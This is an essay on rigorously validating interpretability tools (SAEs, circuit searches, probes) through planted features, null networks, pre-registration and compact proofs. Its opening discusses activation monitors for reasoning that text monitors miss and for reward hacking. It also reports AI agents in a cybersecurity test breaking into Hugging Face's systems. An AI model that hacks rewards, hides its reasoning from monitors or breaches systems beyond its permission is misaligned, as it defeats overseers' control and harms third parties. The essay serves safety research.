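Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team previously concentrated on a complete account of how networks work. One reason it changed is that newer models write out less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text could miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which the text may not reveal.

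Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems that bear directly on safety. It had earlier given SAEs a lower priority after disappointing results.

Companies have also begun to offer monitoring based on activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. This use is relevant because reward hacking, unlike the hidden objective in the first auditing game, can arise without anyone planting it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a test by someone without a commercial interest would be more convincing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as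 new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.

One of the most serious incidents of 2026 shows how little interpretability tools are still used. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on a personal blog, that their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts. He searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

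## What stronger validation would require

Before investigators rely on an interpretability tool, they should know how often it misses what it is meant to detect and how often it reports something that isn't there. No single kind of test gives both rates for a real language model. But the tests have different limitations, so a researcher can combine them.

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the features or circuits it covers | Applying a result to things that nobody tested |
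| 2. Use several generators, each breaking one assumption by degrees | A pass that depends on an assumption the method and the generator share |
| 3. Add known signals to real activations and measure recovery | Misses that occur only against a realistic background |
| 4. Run the method on systems with nothing to find | False discoveries |
| 5. Predict how methods will rank on real tasks, then measure it | Planted scores that don't transfer |
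| 6. Compare the method's answer with one from an independent route | Errors that arise only in networks nobody designed |

### The claim, and what zero misses show

The claim "This SAE finds the model's features" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that the SAE has a matching latent for at least 90 per cent of the features that are single directions in a certain layer and fire on more than 0.1 per cent of tokens.

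Suppose a tester plants 60 such features and the SAE finds them all. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses each feature independently with probability $m$, the chance of no misses among $n$ features is $(1-m)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $m$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

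For 60 features the limit is 4.9 per cent, or about 3/60, so the SAE might still miss one feature in 20. A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, the SAE would have to recover all of 299 planted features.

Planted features are often not independent. If the tester spreads the 60 over five networks, and training succeeds or fails for each network as a whole, the tester has only five independent results and the limit is 45 per cent.

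The limit also applies only to features drawn in the same way as the planted ones. If all 60 planted features were common but 70 per cent of the features the claim covers are rare, an SAE with a perfect test score could still miss every rare feature and 5 per cent of the common ones, which is more than 71 per cent of the total. This is a realistic worry because most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on features with unequal firing rates found almost only the common ones.

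### Generators that bend

A single assumption can determine a test's result. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, changing to unequal firing rates did this for the best design. They also note that earlier synthetic studies typically used about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension.

A generator that breaks an assumption completely shows only that a method fails somewhere. It is more useful to break the assumption by degrees. For example, SAEs assume that a feature keeps the same direction. A tester could plant a feature whose direction swings through an angle $\theta$ as its value changes, with every position equally likely. The best single latent then reproduces this share of the feature's squared length:

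$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin\theta}{2\theta}$$

with $\theta$ in radians. The share is 98 per cent for a swing of 30 degrees, 82 per cent for 90 degrees and 50 per cent for 180 degrees. By increasing the angle in steps, the tester can find the point at which the SAE starts to split the feature into several latents. "Works up to 60 degrees" is a more useful result than a pass on straight features or a failure on circles.

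The tester can do the same with how often features fire together, how rare they are and how much their directions overlap. Changing one property at a time makes a failure easy to explain. A few generators should also change several properties at once, because a real network may well break more than one assumption.

People who did not build the method should write some of the generators, because its builders may write tests that favour it, as may have happened with Kilosort's own benchmark. Keeping some generators secret until the method is finished also helps, because nobody can then tune the method to them.

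Planted features can reveal a bad score as well as a bad method. Chanin included features that his SAEs had no room for, and a good score should not depend on how an SAE handles those. But the targeted probe perturbation score, at its usual setting, had a correlation of 0.42 with the SAEs' true quality on these features and −0.03 on the features they had room for. A developer who tried to improve this score could easily end up improving how an SAE handles the features it has no room for, rather than the ones it does.

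### Real activations and null systems

The hybrid spike-sorting benchmark by Buccino and colleagues is a good example for the third step. They scaled the planted spikes to a range of strengths and moved them along with the drift in the recording. Someone testing an SAE could similarly add a few known directions to a layer's activations, train the SAE on the result and report recovery separately for weak and strong signals. The added directions should appear in particular contexts, alongside things the model already represents, because a direction that appears at random is probably easier to isolate than a natural feature.

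This step measures only recovery, because nobody knows which of the remaining latents are real. The tester could instead train the signal into the model, which would let later layers use it, but narrow fine-tuning can leave a constant trace that reveals the answer.

Stronger validation also requires null tests. The Monte Carlo test with randomised networks shows whether a method scores higher on a trained network than on untrained ones. The tester can estimate how often a method raises a false alarm by counting its reports on the null networks. By the same formula used for zero misses, a method that reports nothing in 20 null networks could still raise a false alarm in up to 14 per cent of such networks.

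The method must keep the same settings in every test. Otherwise its developers could use a strict threshold for the null test and a lenient one for the recovery test, and get good scores on both even if no single threshold would.

### A ranking written down in advance

Next, the tester uses the results on planted features to predict how the methods will rank on a real task. The tester should specify the task, the measure and the smallest difference that will count, and publish the prediction before measuring anything on that task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many published findings turned out to be false.

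A correct prediction of the methods' full order is much harder to put down to luck when there are four methods than when there are three. A random ordering of three methods has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. With four, the chance is 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent.

The measure also has to be precise enough to separate the methods. Chanin scored an unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of the five scores is $s$, two single scores have to differ by at least

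$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.9\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level. For probing with one latent, this came to 0.035 in a version with 5 datasets and only 0.004 in a version with 113. The larger version also fitted its probes more carefully, but using more data is an obvious way to make the other measures more precise.

These thresholds don't account for random variation between SAE training runs. Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants three times each, and only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. A tester should therefore train each method several times and start with methods that differ substantially.

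If the prediction fails, the planted test may be unrealistic, or good features may not help with the task. Either way, people should not use the planted scores to choose a method for that task.

### Answers from ordinarily trained networks

Every planted answer comes from somebody's idea of what a network might contain. Researchers can avoid this by training a small network in the ordinary way and then working out how it computes its output. Their explanation could be wrong, so it needs its own check, such as a mathematical proof.

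Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had one attention head each and no MLPs, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. They all worked in much the same way, with the head attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 57, 56, 56, 56, the 57 therefore gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or 53 per cent of the attention, which is more than the three 56s get together.

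The researchers then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Running a network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs gives its exact accuracy, but this is slow and would be infeasible for a larger network. A compact proof requires checking far fewer cases, with worst-case assumptions about anything the explanation leaves out. An accurate explanation leaves out little, so the bound stays close to the true accuracy, but the bound drops if the explanation misses something important.

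| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying as separate steps | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignore which parts of the network barely vary | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Treating attention and copying separately cuts the computation by a factor of about four million. This works because, in a network of this kind, correct answers on certain inputs with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on inputs that mix them. Between the last two rows, using one more fact about the network doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

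The bound can therefore serve as a grade for the explanation. The explanation is that attention depends only on the size of the number. This was almost exactly true, since the component for size was about 620 times as large as the next one. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

But a poor grade doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. In one proof, a cruder bound on the leftover errors lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63 per cent to almost zero, with the same network and explanation. Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. If 100 errors are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for 100. Such allowances can multiply from one part of a network to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short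 explanation for why the errors don't build up in practice. They also found no way to prove that the copying step works without heavy computation, and they left networks with MLPs to future work.

Even so, the 151 networks would make a useful test. A tester could run a circuit search or an SAE on them and check whether it reveals the preference for larger numbers and the copying. A proof can show that an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy without ruling out others, so a method that gives a different answer is not necessarily wrong.

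*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations of a network's mechanism, regardless of the method that produced them. The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) find circuits that provably agree with a vision model throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just on sampled images. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because a method could consistently return the same wrong circuit.

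### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report six things about any explanation. The example in the table is an invented study of how a language model chooses between "is" and "are".

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour, the inputs, the questions to answer, the permitted explanations and the measure of error | Verb choice in short English sentences, explained by sets of attention heads |
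| Residual error | How far the best explanation still falls short | The circuit alone picks the wrong verb in 8% of sentences |
| Identifiability | Whether the evidence singles out one explanation | Two circuits fit equally well, so the study lists both |
| Uncertainty | How much the result varies with data, seeds and analysis choices | The error ranges from 6 to 11% over ten samples of sentences |
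| Nulls | Which null systems the researchers tried, and the results | No circuit from 20 randomised copies has an error below 40% |
| Scope | The kind of claim, its assumptions and the alternatives that remain | Causal, for short statements; questions untested |

A large residual error can be a sign that the permitted explanations are the wrong kind. For instance, if even the best set of directions leaves a large error, the linear representation hypothesis probably describes that part of the network poorly.

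The workflow still lets researchers choose a target that favours their preferred explanation, but it makes the choice visible. Researchers also can't remove an ambiguity by asking fewer questions. If two circuits both match the correct answers to a set of questions, they also match the answers to any subset, and other circuits may then match too.

According to the paper, people should be able to state these choices when asked, but they don't need to use its mathematical notation. The paper exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation, because those studies are about the reader, not the network.

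### A recent check, step by step

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, so that people would have to label its latents only once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent should mean the same in all of them. Latent 8319, for example, responds to the word "free" in every model. On average, the shared dictionary explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs.

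In an appendix, Ognev and colleagues describe planting 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, and repeating the test with five random seeds. Requiring all the models to use the same latent for the same concept lost no concepts compared with matching latents to concepts separately for each model (the ratio between the two recovery rates was 1.000). The shared dictionary also recovered more concepts than separate SAEs, with the largest gain in the smallest model. Recovery collapsed in a control without sharing.

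This supports the claim that a single dictionary can serve several networks without recovering fewer concepts, if the networks represent the same concepts as directions. The result is informative because forcing the models to share latents could easily have reduced recovery. But the appendix doesn't give the recovery rate itself, and the ratio would be 1.000 whether both approaches found 500 of the 512 concepts or 50.

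The check doesn't test whether real language models have the same concepts, or what happens when they share only some of them. Training pushes the models towards agreement, since it rewards each model's latents for reconstructing the activations of the others. The researchers confirmed only 24 of the real models' 32,768 latents as responding in a single model. The models may share nearly all their concepts, or the method may tend to miss concepts that only one model has. A generator with 400 shared concepts and 112 private ones would help decide between these explanations.

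The synthetic models also have only two to four concepts per dimension, while the dictionary for the real models has 16 to 28 latents per dimension. A second series of tests could raise the number of concepts in steps until recovery starts to fall.

Ognev and colleagues also ran a null test on the real models. They shuffled latents among others that fire about equally often, and none of 100 shuffles produced as much agreement between the models as the real pairing. This rules out chance, but the agreement could still arise because all four models processed the same text. Heap and colleagues found that random transformers keep words distinguishable, so a dictionary shared by four random transformers might also have a latent for "free". Ognev and colleagues found that the agreement largely persists on Wikipedia articles not used to train the dictionary, and they conclude that it comes from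 the models and not from the training text. But random transformers would presumably agree on new text as well. The obvious null test is to train the shared dictionary on randomised models.

Not all the shared latents are word detectors, though. One responds to positive judgements in both English and French, which is hard to imagine in a random network. The researchers also labelled 90 latents independently for each model, and 88 received the same label in all four. This is good evidence that many latents keep their meaning across models. But the researchers had selected most of the candidates partly because their activations agreed, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. They also caution that most SAE metrics are proxies, and that a system could do well on all of theirs even if its labels failed to transfer.

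### Cost, and structure nobody thought of

The synthetic tests take little compute. Six generators with five settings each and three training runs per setting would require 90 SAEs, which would take 30 hours to train on a single processor if each took 20 minutes.

Null tests can take much more compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several nulls need at most one pass through the network. That is true for a probe or a circuit search, but an SAE has to be retrained on each null network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each SAE on a language model, so 20 nulls would take about 240 hours. For the shared dictionary, which trains in about four hours, 20 nulls would take about 80 hours, compared with roughly 260 for the whole project.

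Hybrid tests also need many runs, because the tester can add only a few signals at a time. The main comparison by Buccino and colleagues consisted of 1,060 computing jobs. They estimate that these would have taken about 1,700 hours on one workstation, but running many in parallel cut the time to 26 hours. Reverse-engineering a network takes expert labour, which is harder to speed up. It makes sense to put the most effort into validating tools that will inform serious decisions, such as whether to release a model, and much less into testing an early hypothesis.

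A more basic problem is that no finite set of generators can cover structure that nobody has thought of. If a method passes ten independently written generators, its failure rate on further generators of the same sort could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the formula for zero misses. That figure doesn't apply to a language model, which is not a random draw from a collection of generators.

The last two steps help because they don't require listing the possible surprises in advance. If real networks contain unknown structure that affects a task, the predicted ranking may be wrong. In a reverse-engineered network, unknown structure would appear as unexplained error and lower the guaranteed accuracy. Surprises that affect neither the chosen tasks nor the small networks would remain hidden.

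Once researchers have found such a structure, they can add it to the next generator, as AFNI's maintainers did when they gave their simulated noise a longer tail.
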